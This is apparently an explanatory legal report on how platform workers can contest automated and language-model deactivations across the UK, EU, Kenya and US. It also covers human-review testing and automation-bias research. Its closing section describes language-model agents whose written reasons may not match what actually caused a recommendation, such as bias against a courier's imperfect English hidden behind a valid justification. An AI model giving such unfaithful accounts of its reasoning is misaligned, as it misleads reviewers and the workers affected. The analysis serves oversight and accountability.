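A worker could make a similar claim against a language-model agent if it gave less credit to replies written in imperfect English, because this could disadvantage workers of particular national origins. The invented courier's problem is different, because any worker's message about a back gate could go missing. Discrimination law doesn't help with such mistakes unless they affect a protected group more than others.

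### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They protect people whatever their employment status, so a self-employed courier can use them.

The old rule, like Article 22 of the GDPR, prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new rule generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. A platform would therefore find it harder to justify an automatic suspension based on a face check than one based on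 three customer complaints.

A UK platform may let software suspend a courier and bring in a person only if the courier objects, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide on every suspension.

A decision is solely automated under the Act if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If an employee approved an agent's recommendation in two seconds without opening the file, the courier could argue that the safeguards apply. The safeguards don't apply if the employee studied the file, and the courier then has no right to the written reasons that the directive would require.

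Since June 2026, organisations must also have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days. A worker can then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, or go to court. A court can award compensation and order the platform to comply, such as by carrying out the human review. It has no general power under these rules to decide that three disputed complaints were too little evidence for a suspension.

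UK courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on explanations into account, but it doesn't bind them because the EU's Court of Justice issued it after Brexit.

### Why UK drivers went to court in Amsterdam

From 2020, drivers from the UK brought data claims against Uber in the Netherlands, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Some had lost their accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know the company's grounds.

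The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber's Dutch company controlled their data. The GDPR lets people sue a company where it is established, and it covers data that an EU establishment processes even if the person lives outside the EU. The claim also did not depend on whether the drivers were employees. The Amsterdam appeal court largely sided with them in 2023.

UK drivers can still use this route as long as a company in the EU controls the data. The Platform Work Directive, however, covers only work done inside the EU. A driver in Birmingham could therefore use Dutch courts to find out why Uber closed an account, but could not demand the directive's two-week review.

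### Mbugua v Bolt in Kenya

Kennedy Wainaina Mbugua had driven for the ride-hailing company Bolt since April 2021. On 15 May 2023, according to a case summary by MZIZI Africa, a woman contacted him to say that another driver was using his account. Mbugua could no longer log in, and he found rides on the account that he had not driven. Two days later, someone withdrew money from it. He tried repeatedly to reach Bolt, got no answer, and went to the police.

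On 18 May Mbugua appealed to the Transport Licensing Appeals Board, a tribunal that reviews licensing decisions by the National Transport and Safety Authority (NTSA). Shahidi News' *Bolt To Pay Driver Sh1 Million For Unfairly Deactivating His Account* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. The board found that Bolt had deactivated his account in response to his complaint, without a fair procedure.

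Its legal basis was Article 47 of the Constitution, which gives everyone a right to administrative action that is lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair. The Fair Administrative Action Act 2015 sets out what this requires, including prior notice, a chance to respond, written reasons and access to the evidence. The Act also covers private bodies whose decisions affect a person's rights or interests, so the constitutional rule can apply to a ride-hailing company. Kenya's 2022 ride-hailing regulations also require companies to have deactivation procedures that meet the standard of Article 47.

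Bolt offered little beyond denials, so the board largely accepted Mbugua's version. On 31 October 2023 it ruled that the company had acted "capriciously and with impunity". It ordered Bolt to restore his access, refund the withdrawn money and pay Ksh 6,000 for each of 168 days without work. That came to Ksh 1,008,000, or roughly $6,700 at the time. The board also gave Bolt 48 hours to file proof that it complied with the regulations. If Bolt disobeyed, its licence, which the NTSA had renewed the day before the ruling, would be suspended from 3 November.

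In May 2025 the High Court quashed the whole decision, including the award (Kenya Law, *Republic v Transport Licensing Appeals Board*, 2025). The board can hear appeals only against decisions of the NTSA, and the NTSA had made no decision about Mbugua. His appeal form referred to a decision of 17 or 18 May, but it contained a list of complaints about Bolt, which the company had to answer for the first time before an appeals body. Justice Aburili held that Mbugua should have taken the complaints to the NTSA first.

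Bolt had challenged only the board's jurisdiction, so the High Court did not decide whether the deactivation was fair or whether Article 47 binds platforms. Another driver can still make the same argument, but can't cite the Ksh 1 million as a precedent.

That driver would have to choose the forum more carefully. The NTSA can suspend or cancel a company's licence, which puts pressure on the platform but doesn't itself reopen an account. A petition to the High Court under Article 47 and the 2015 Act looks more promising for reinstatement or lost earnings. The Act normally requires people to use any internal appeal first, so the driver should keep proof of having tried.

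### The data complaint and Kenya's rule on automated decisions

The board had declined to rule on privacy and sent Mbugua to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, where he complained in March 2024. Bolt blamed a phishing attack, saying Mbugua had given fraudsters his identity card, password and a confirmation code over WhatsApp. It also admitted that one of its support agents had wrongly advised the person who wrote in to share a government ID, which contributed to the change of account details.

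In June 2024 the Commissioner found that Bolt had violated Mbugua's right of access to his data and ordered the company to pay Ksh 500,000, or about 83 days at the board's daily rate. MZIZI Africa's summary lists no appeal, so this award appears to have lasted, unlike the larger and more publicised one. However, the case concerned access to data after an account takeover, not an algorithm's decision.

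In Kenya, section 35 of the Data Protection Act 2019 covers such decisions. It resembles the GDPR's Article 22, including its limit to solely automated decisions. The organisation must notify the person, who can then object and ask for a new decision. *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda Data Protection*, published by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, notes that an objection must come within a "reasonable time", whereas Uganda allows 21 days. Appeals against the Commissioner's decisions go to the High Court, which is independent but may be slow and expensive for a single driver.

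Section 35 therefore has the same gap as the GDPR when an employee approves a model's recommendation. Article 47 of the Constitution doesn't, because it requires a fair procedure whatever technology is used. It may therefore be the better basis for contesting a language-model manager's decision.

### Other Kenyan litigation

Kenya's transport workers' union has tried to take the constitutional argument further. In November 2025 it gave Uber, Bolt and several regulators 14 days' notice of a petition to the Employment and Labour Relations Court, according to *Uber and Bolt Accused of Exploiting Drivers in Kenyan Court Case* (Thitu, 2025). The planned petition relied on Article 47 and the constitutional right to fair labour practices to challenge what the union's general secretary called "digital dismissal". Drivers can't rely on the notice as law because it only announced a planned petition.

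Bolt challenged the 2022 regulations themselves. In 2026 Justice Aburili declared key parts unconstitutional, partly because the government had begun to enforce them before Parliament scrutinised them. She suspended that declaration for 12 months so that the government could fix the rules. But Mwanaspoti's *Blow to Uber and Bolt drivers as court blocks 18pc commission cap* reports that she immediately stopped the NTSA from enforcing two provisions: an 18% cap on the platforms' commission and a duty to keep detailed trip data for three years. ALN Kenya, the law firm that represented Bolt, describes the orders the same way.

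Neither account lists the deactivation rules among the blocked provisions, so the rules appear to remain enforceable for now. They could lapse with the rest if the government misses the deadline. Drivers would then still have Article 47 and the 2015 Act, but would lose the rules that specify what a ride-hailing company must do.

The end of the data duty, which the court objected to as continuous surveillance of passengers and drivers, could also make a deactivation harder to contest. Three years of pickup times and locations might have helped a driver disprove a complaint. Drivers should now request this data before the company deletes it.

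Bolt's contracting company is Estonian, and many other platforms in Kenya are also foreign. Being foreign doesn't by itself prevent a platform from being sued in Kenya. In 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to proceed with claims against Meta, which had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign corporation.

### New York City's just-cause law

In most of the United States, a platform can end a contractor's access at any time for almost any reason. Federal laws on dismissal and workplace discrimination mostly apply only to employees, but Section 1981, a civil rights statute, prohibits racial discrimination in contracts and so covers contractors too.

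New York City tried to give ride-hailing drivers much stronger protection with Local Law 52 of 2026, which the City Council passed over the mayor's veto by 46 votes to 5. Under the law, after a 30-day probation period, Uber and Lyft could deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or because another law required it. The company would have to prove its reason was more likely than not to be true, according to a lawyer's reading of the law in *Uber and Lyft Sue NYC Over the Deactivation Law* (Tenenbaum, 2026). A driver who won in court would also recover legal fees, which makes small claims worth a lawyer's time.

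New York State Senate's *A. 10101*, a state bill with the same section numbers, illustrates what "just cause" involves. The person deciding the case would consider whether the driver knew the rule, whether the company applied it consistently, whether it investigated fairly, and whether deactivation was reasonable given the driver's history. Unless it alleged egregious misconduct, the company would have to use progressive discipline, such as warnings or training, before deactivating a driver, and it couldn't count warnings more than a year old.

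When a serious allegation turns out to be unsubstantiated, the bill also limits back pay, which starts to accrue only 15 days after deactivation. A driver who normally earns $200 a day and wins after 60 days would receive $9,000 instead of $12,000, before any deduction for other earnings.

The city's law would require 14 days' notice for most deactivations. For violence, account sharing or repeated fraud, the company could deactivate a driver at once but would have to send written reasons within five days. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) would count a block as a deactivation only after 72 continuous hours, or 168 hours in total within a year. If customer interactions or job performance contributed to the decision, the driver would receive the full text of customers' comments and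 complaints, with identifying details removed and each removal logged. The company could withhold its fraud-detection techniques but would have to list any document it withheld.

Under a just-cause rule, a company that received three fraud complaints like the courier's about a ride-hailing driver could call them a pattern and block the account immediately, but it would have to prove the fraud if the driver challenged the block. The driver wouldn't need to find out whether a threshold rule, a fraud score or a language model had flagged the case, or whether the model's explanation was accurate. Data protection law, by contrast, mainly gives workers information about a decision.

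If the company had a valid reason but sent a late or incomplete notice, the driver would not get the account back. The proposed remedy is $500 and an order to issue a proper notice.

### The companies' lawsuits

None of this is in force, because on 21 July 2026, a week before the law was due to start, Judge Gregory Woods of the federal court in Manhattan blocked it while the case continues. The US Constitution restricts laws that severely impair existing contracts, and *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that Woods thought the companies would probably show that this one "protects a narrow class of drivers" without serving a broader social or economic interest.

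Uber and Lyft also argued that the law violated their rights to due process and free speech and kept dangerous drivers on the road. But the law lets companies remove a driver immediately over alleged violence or sexual assault, which weakens the safety argument. As Tenenbaum argues, the real dispute is over less clear cases, such as low ratings, contested complaints and drivers flagged by an algorithm. The companies have a stronger point about old cases, because drivers deactivated in the previous seven years could ask for reinstatement, and thousands might do so, according to Quartz (2026).

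Woods's order is preliminary, so he has not made a final ruling on whether the law is unconstitutional. According to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*, unions and workers' advocates have asked the federal appeals court to lift the block. Passing the state bill wouldn't avoid the problem, because the same constitutional restriction applies to states.

A separate city law, Local Law 34, would protect delivery workers, including couriers, from January 2027. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop it on 28 October. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes their complaint, which is directly relevant to the invented courier. Uber says it doesn't disclose the details when it deactivates a courier for fraud, because other couriers could use them to evade detection. Instacart argues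 that even limited detail can reveal which customer complained.

Both concerns are real, but they don't justify withholding every detail. The courier already knows which three orders are in dispute and where each customer lives. Telling the courier that the phone was 350 metres away on the third order would reveal little about the fraud score and would prompt the courier to mention the back gate.

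The companies also describe deactivation as rare. Instacart reports deactivating about 5% of its workers in the past year, around 600 of 12,000, and Amazon reports 2.9% of about 73,400, or roughly 2,100. Lebowitz's report doesn't show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

### California, Washington and Colorado

California's Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, prevents employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to International Business Times' *California Adds New AI Protections For Workers* (2026). The law may not protect most app-based drivers and couriers in the state, because they are not employees. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, lets companies that meet certain conditions treat them as contractors. Unless the new law's definitions include contractors, a courier would have to prove employee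 status before using it.

Under Proposition 22, a company may end a driver's contract only on a ground stated in that contract, and must provide an appeals process. But the company writes the grounds, and the measure doesn't require an independent person to decide the appeal.

In Washington State, a 2022 law lets ride-hailing drivers contest a deactivation with help from a driver resource centre, which can obtain the company's explanation and the information the company relied on. If informal talks fail, a panel that includes a neutral member decides whether the company had just cause and can award back pay. Of the US systems described here, only this one already gives ride-hailing drivers the right to a decision by someone outside the company.

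A separate city ordinance has covered delivery workers in Seattle since January 2025. It requires companies to have reasonable deactivation policies, give 14 days' notice in most cases and provide an internal way to challenge a deactivation. Uber and Instacart challenged it as a violation of free speech, but in 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block it. That court and Judge Woods considered different constitutional arguments, so the Seattle ruling gives New York only limited help.

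Colorado passed two laws in 2024, one for ride-hailing drivers and one for delivery drivers. The laws require companies to disclose their deactivation policies, explain their decisions and let drivers ask for reconsideration. The company still reviews its own decision, which makes the procedure closer to California's than to Washington's.

### What arbitration clauses do

US platform workers may be unable to take even a strong claim to court, because their contracts usually contain an arbitration clause. These clauses send disputes to a private decision-maker and often stop workers from suing as a group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection expects that "virtually all private actions" under Local Law 52 would go to arbitration, because Uber and Lyft both use such clauses.

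An arbitrator could still order reinstatement and back pay. But the hearing is private, the losing side has few grounds for appeal, and the decision isn't binding in later cases. If one faulty model suspended a thousand drivers, each might have to prove the fault separately, without knowing what the others had found.

Federal arbitration law exempts some transport workers. Several appeals courts have held that ride-hailing drivers don't qualify, but some have applied the exemption to drivers who make the last local delivery of goods shipped from another state. Workers can also use arbitration to their advantage by filing many claims at once, since the company normally pays most of the fees for each case. In 2019 Uber agreed to pay at least $146 million to settle most of about 60,000 arbitration claims about drivers' employment status.

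A complaint to a public agency avoids the clause, because the agency never signed the contract. In New York, the department would bring the case before the city's administrative tribunal. But under the state bill, it would investigate only "if resources permit", so a driver could have to choose between private arbitration and a long wait.

### The routes compared

The table shows the main routes as they stood in early December 2026.

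| Place and claim | Who hears it | What the worker can get | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: discrimination or whistleblowing | Employment tribunal | Compensation | Available; Manjang settled without a ruling |
| UK: solely automated decision | The platform, then the regulator or a court | Human review, compensation | In force since February 2026 |
| UK drivers: GDPR claim against a Dutch company | Dutch courts | Data and, for solely automated decisions, an explanation | Available |
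| Kenya: unfair procedure (Article 47) | High Court, normally after an internal appeal | A new decision, possibly compensation | Available in principle; Mbugua's award quashed |
| Kenya: breach of ride-hailing regulations | NTSA, then the appeals board | Action against the company's licence | Uncertain after the 12-month suspension ends |
| Kenya: data protection | Data Commissioner, then the High Court | Compensation, access to data, a fresh decision | Available; Mbugua awarded Ksh 500,000 |
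| New York City: ride-hailing drivers | City agency or arbitrator | Reinstatement, back pay | Blocked; appeal pending |
| New York City: delivery workers | Independent appeals process | A challenge to the deactivation | Due in January 2027; companies suing |
| California: app-based drivers and couriers | The platform | Internal appeal | In force |
| Washington: ride-hailing drivers | Panel with a neutral member | Just-cause review, back pay | In force |
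| Colorado: ride-hailing and delivery drivers | The platform | Reasons, reconsideration | In force |

### The new international convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first international treaty on platform work. The treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), covers platform workers whatever their employment status, although a country may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms.

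Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. Under Article 15, a worker can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. The worker can also ask for a review if the platform withholds pay, suspends or deactivates the account, or ends the contract. Article 17 prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

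Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) presents explanation and review as rights that workers gain from the treaty. But the treaty's wording gives governments a lot of discretion. Platforms must respond "without unreasonable delay", with no fixed number of days, and provide reviews "as appropriate". They must also have "appropriate human involvement", a weaker requirement than the EU directive's rule on suspensions.

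Article 15 also applies only where an automated system has "generated" the decision, while the EU directive covers systems that make or support decisions. If an employee agrees with an agent's recommendation, the platform could say that the employee generated the decision. A government can close this gap by defining "generated" broadly in its own law.

The convention would help with cross-border disputes like Mbugua's. Article 19 favours the law of the country where the work takes place, and Article 21 requires easy access to fair and effective dispute resolution. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification. Since the ILO adopted it on 12 June 2026, no worker can rely on it as binding law before June 2027.

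## Making sure a person really takes the decision

Many of the rights described so far depend on whether a person or a program took the decision, so a platform usually benefits if it can show that an employee approved a suspension. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to tell whether that employee really took the decision.

The main rulings concern older software (fraud-detection rules, star ratings and a credit score). Some experiments on how people review machine advice do use language models, but in hiring, medicine and question answering, so they apply to platform work only by analogy.

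### The Amsterdam deactivation judgment

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Three worked in the UK and one in Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). In October 2020, with support from drivers' unions, they went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that an algorithm had dismissed them in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

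The accusations began with a program called ERAF. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how it uses dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud. For example, a driver who repeatedly cancels rides within a short time may trigger a signal for "cancellation fraud". Signals went to Uber's risk team in Kraków, Poland. Uber said that two members of the team took the final decision, and that its protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

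On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this procedure, holding that the decisions were not fully automated, because two employees had to agree on each deactivation (WageIndicator's *March 2021* summarises the ruling). On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Summaries of the case can be misleading. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, for instance, describes the appeal but gives the first court's finding of "meaningful human intervention" as the outcome.

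*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains why the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had said in its own privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated users identified as fraudsters. Its deactivation messages were very general and named no concrete conduct. Uber also didn't explain how its employees had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them respond.

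The court found that Uber had failed to show what the team in Kraków contributed, not that the team never opened the files. This matters for workers because only the platform has the logs, and a driver could hardly prove what a reviewer did. Biber mentions the team's location as one of the court's considerations, but distance is a poor test by itself, because a reviewer in Kraków can still phone a driver in London, and working in the same city doesn't stop a reviewer from approving a suspension without reading anything.

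The remaining driver, plaintiff 3, lost. Uber had told this driver in its message what conduct led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver beforehand. The court found it plausible, because of the interview, that a person had really intervened.

Plaintiff 3 therefore got a chance to respond but no right to learn how the fraud software worked, because the court limited that right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* and points out that Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. The interview shows that a person took part, but it is weak evidence that the person made the decision, since someone can interview a driver and then do whatever the software recommended.

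### The trade-secret defence and the €584,000 penalty

Uber refused to explain its fraud detection, arguing that drivers could use the information to get around it and competitors could profit from it. As Metikoš explains, the appeal court rejected this argument and considered a complete refusal neither proportionate nor necessary, because Uber could disclose part of the information and still protect its secrets. Uber had to tell the drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight they carried "at an aggregate level". For cancellation fraud, Uber might say that the number of cancellations and the time between them mattered most, without disclosing the exact cut-offs.

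Uber then sent only further information about its human review. On 5 October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, which is 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day, and refused to cap the penalty. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) gives its account of the ruling in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

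According to the union, Uber again argued that people had made the decisions. The judge rejected this and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model. Three years after going to court, the two drivers were still waiting for an explanation.

The court in their case ordered the disclosure of information. A separate Amsterdam judgment in 2021 ordered Uber to reinstate drivers, but it was a default judgment, given because Uber put up no defence, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

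### The Dutch regulator's fine

In the Amsterdam case, Uber could point to a review team. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), later examined deactivations in which it found no human decision, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000.

The investigation began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. Uber's software automatically blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

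The AP found that this breached the ban on fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 46% of the legal maximum. The AP has not published how many drivers the software affected, and its summary does not divide the sum between the two breaches. The amount is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a regulator would fine a less serious breach, such as a human review that was too quick.

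Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine "disproportionate". *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's statement that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The last claim covers only permanent deactivation, so it doesn't rule out software imposing a temporary block by itself, which the Platform Work Directive forbids. The EDPB does say that Uber has stopped the violations.

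Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. If the AP's factual findings stand, the Article 22 question is fairly easy, because nobody reviewed the blocks before they took effect. A platform that uses a language-model agent is more likely to have an employee who receives a recommendation and clicks "approve", as in the Amsterdam case.

### When a recommendation is already the decision

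The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar division of labour in the case of SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained only the basic principles and withheld the rest as a business secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

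The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had reported that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had described the lender's part in such a case as purely formal in an earlier opinion, which Biber discusses.

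The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency knows, but could say that it hadn't made the decision.

The same reasoning fits a language-model agent well. Suppose an agent recommends suspending the courier from the invented case, and an employee approves. If employees at that platform follow the agent almost every time, the courier can argue that the recommendation was the decision and that the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. The platform could respond that SCHUFA involved two companies, while here one company runs the model and employs the reviewer, so it can't send the courier elsewhere for an explanation. But the courier can still be left without one, because the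 employee can't explain why the model recommended suspension and the platform can say that the model didn't decide.

A high approval rate is ambiguous, however. If employees approve 98 of every 100 recommendations, the agent may be right 98 times, or nobody may be checking. Under SCHUFA, it matters how strongly the final decision depends on the machine's output, which an approval rate can help show. But a regulator can't tell from the rate whether the employees would notice a mistake.

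### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias means deferring too much to a machine, either by disregarding evidence that contradicts it or by not looking for any. The most direct way to measure this bias is to give people advice that researchers know is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but still fell from 82% to about 46%. The suggestions came without written reasons.

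A language model can also write a paragraph that argues for its recommendation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such explanations affected 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that a platform's recommendations should link each claim to the complaint or message behind it. It also suggests that a mistaken explanation is most dangerous when it is consistent, because the reviewer gets no warning from the text.

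In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, to each diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. The sample is small and the model is now old, but the errors lowered scores even though the doctors had the training that platforms usually offer as a safeguard.

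The experiment closest to algorithmic management is about hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With a severely biased one, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. Participants had no real vacancy to fill and nobody to answer to, so professional reviewers might be more careful. But participants also had no queue of other files waiting, so professionals who do might be less careful.

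Not every study finds that people trust machines too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is only slightly reassuring for the courier. If people defer to any confident advice they receive first, a platform wouldn't solve the problem by having a junior employee write the recommendation instead of a model.

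The design of the review task also affects how readily people accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting it, such as making their own choice first or waiting for the advice to appear. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they reported. Platforms could easily create the same problem by letting a reviewer approve a suspension with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it.

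Current models make fewer mistakes than the models in these experiments, which reduces the number of wrong suspensions. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to open the full chat for the next one.

### The argument that human oversight protects bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) uses evidence of this kind to attack human oversight rules altogether. Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them and, worse, that the rules make faulty software seem acceptable. An agency can justify a system it would otherwise struggle to defend by saying that a person always has the last word. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the people who chose the software.

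Green writes about governments, but the argument applies to platforms too. Suppose a platform's agent wrongly suspends couriers who deliver to buildings with two entrances. If an employee reviews each suspension, the platform can blame the mistakes on individual employees and leave the agent unchanged, even though an employee may have had only a minute to approve a recommendation that looked reasonable.

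One reply is that workers have already gained something from these rules. The three successful drivers in Amsterdam obtained a right to an explanation because the law distinguishes a real human decision from a symbolic one, and the Dutch fine depends on the same distinction. Otherwise, Uber could have defended the software's decisions without showing what its staff had done. A person can also do things that a model may be unable or unauthorised to do, such as phoning the customer about the back gate or making an exception for an unusual case.

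This reply works only if courts keep checking whether the person who signed a decision really made it, as the Amsterdam appeal court did and the first court did not. Green proposes that before an organisation relies on human oversight, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, rather than simply remove people. That seems the right standard for platforms. An employee's approval should count for little until the platform can show how often its employees catch a wrong recommendation.

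### Testing a review team

European data protection regulators' guidelines, which Metikoš cites, say that human involvement can't be just symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's 2025 Act requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Neither specifies what a platform should measure. The Amsterdam judgment and the experiments suggest five tests, most of which a regulator could carry out with the platform's logs.

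A reviewer needs the authority to reject the software's recommendation and keep the account open without asking a manager. That authority isn't enough if the platform penalises reviewers for using it, for example by setting an hourly case target that leaves no time for rejections. The directive protects reviewers from punishment for overriding the software, but a regulator should also check whether rejecting a recommendation takes more steps than approving it.

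The reviewer must also have access to the raw evidence. In the courier's case, this means the three complaints, the phone's location and the whole chat, including the message about the back gate. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can do little more than agree with it. The file should also include the courier's own answer. The interview decided the outcome for plaintiff 3, and the lack of any contact counted against Uber in the other three cases.

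Time per case is easy to check. If the complaints, chat and account history come to 1,500 words, reading them at 250 words a minute takes six minutes. If the typical reviewer approves such cases after 40 seconds, the platform can't credibly say that the reviewer read the file. A long time proves less, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The log should therefore also show which documents the reviewer opened.

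Advice that reviewers see first influences their decisions, so a platform can ask the reviewer to read the evidence and record a provisional decision before revealing the agent's recommendation. If the reviewer then changes the decision, the log shows the change, and it can be questioned in a later appeal. The agent's summary can point to a conclusion almost as clearly as a recommendation does, so hiding the recommendation to suspend a worker is not enough if the reviewer still starts from that summary.

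The most informative test is to plant errors. The platform takes old cases in which it now knows the worker did nothing wrong, attaches a convincing recommendation to suspend, and mixes them into the normal queue. It must make sure that an approval doesn't suspend anyone's real account. The errors should resemble those an agent would make, such as a summary that leaves out a message still present in the full chat.

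If reviewers approve 85 of 100 planted wrong suspensions, they catch only 15%. If 40 of the agent's next 1,000 recommendations are wrong suspensions and reviewers catch them at the same rate, they would stop about 6 and approve about 34. With a sample of 100, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%, but even 23% would be too low to support a claim of effective review. With only ten planted cases and two caught, the range would be about 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be useful.

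The queue also needs cases in which suspension was correct, because a team that rejects every recommendation would catch all the planted errors without reading a file. A team that rejects 15 of 100 wrong suspensions and 14 of 100 correct ones is hardly telling them apart. Reviewers who know which week the test takes place will probably read more carefully that week, so the planted cases should arrive in small numbers throughout the year.

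## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

An employee who reviews an agent's recommendation and a courier who disputes it both start from the reasons the agent wrote. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether such reasons match what led the model to its answer. They often match, at least roughly, but sometimes they don't, and readers can rarely tell from the text alone.

These experiments all test language models, not the older scoring software, but they use exam questions, medical cases and short profiles instead of real suspensions. In the experiments closest to platform work, a model compares two job applicants or predicts whether an employee will quit.

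### Cause, justification and story

When a platform gives a courier the "reason" for a suspension, the word can mean the cause, which is whatever in the courier's file or the model's instructions led the model to write "suspend". It can also mean a justification, which is a fact that entitles the platform to suspend someone under its own rules. Or it can mean just a plausible story.

Suppose a courier receives this notice: "We suspended your account because three customers reported missing orders within twelve days." If the fraud policy allows a suspension after three such complaints, the stated reason justifies the decision, and anyone with the policy and the file can check this. But the complaints caused the suspension only if they led the language model to recommend it. The model might have been influenced by the courier's clumsy English in the support chat, and would have recommended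 a warning for a fluent writer with the same complaints. The notice would then give a valid justification but the wrong cause.

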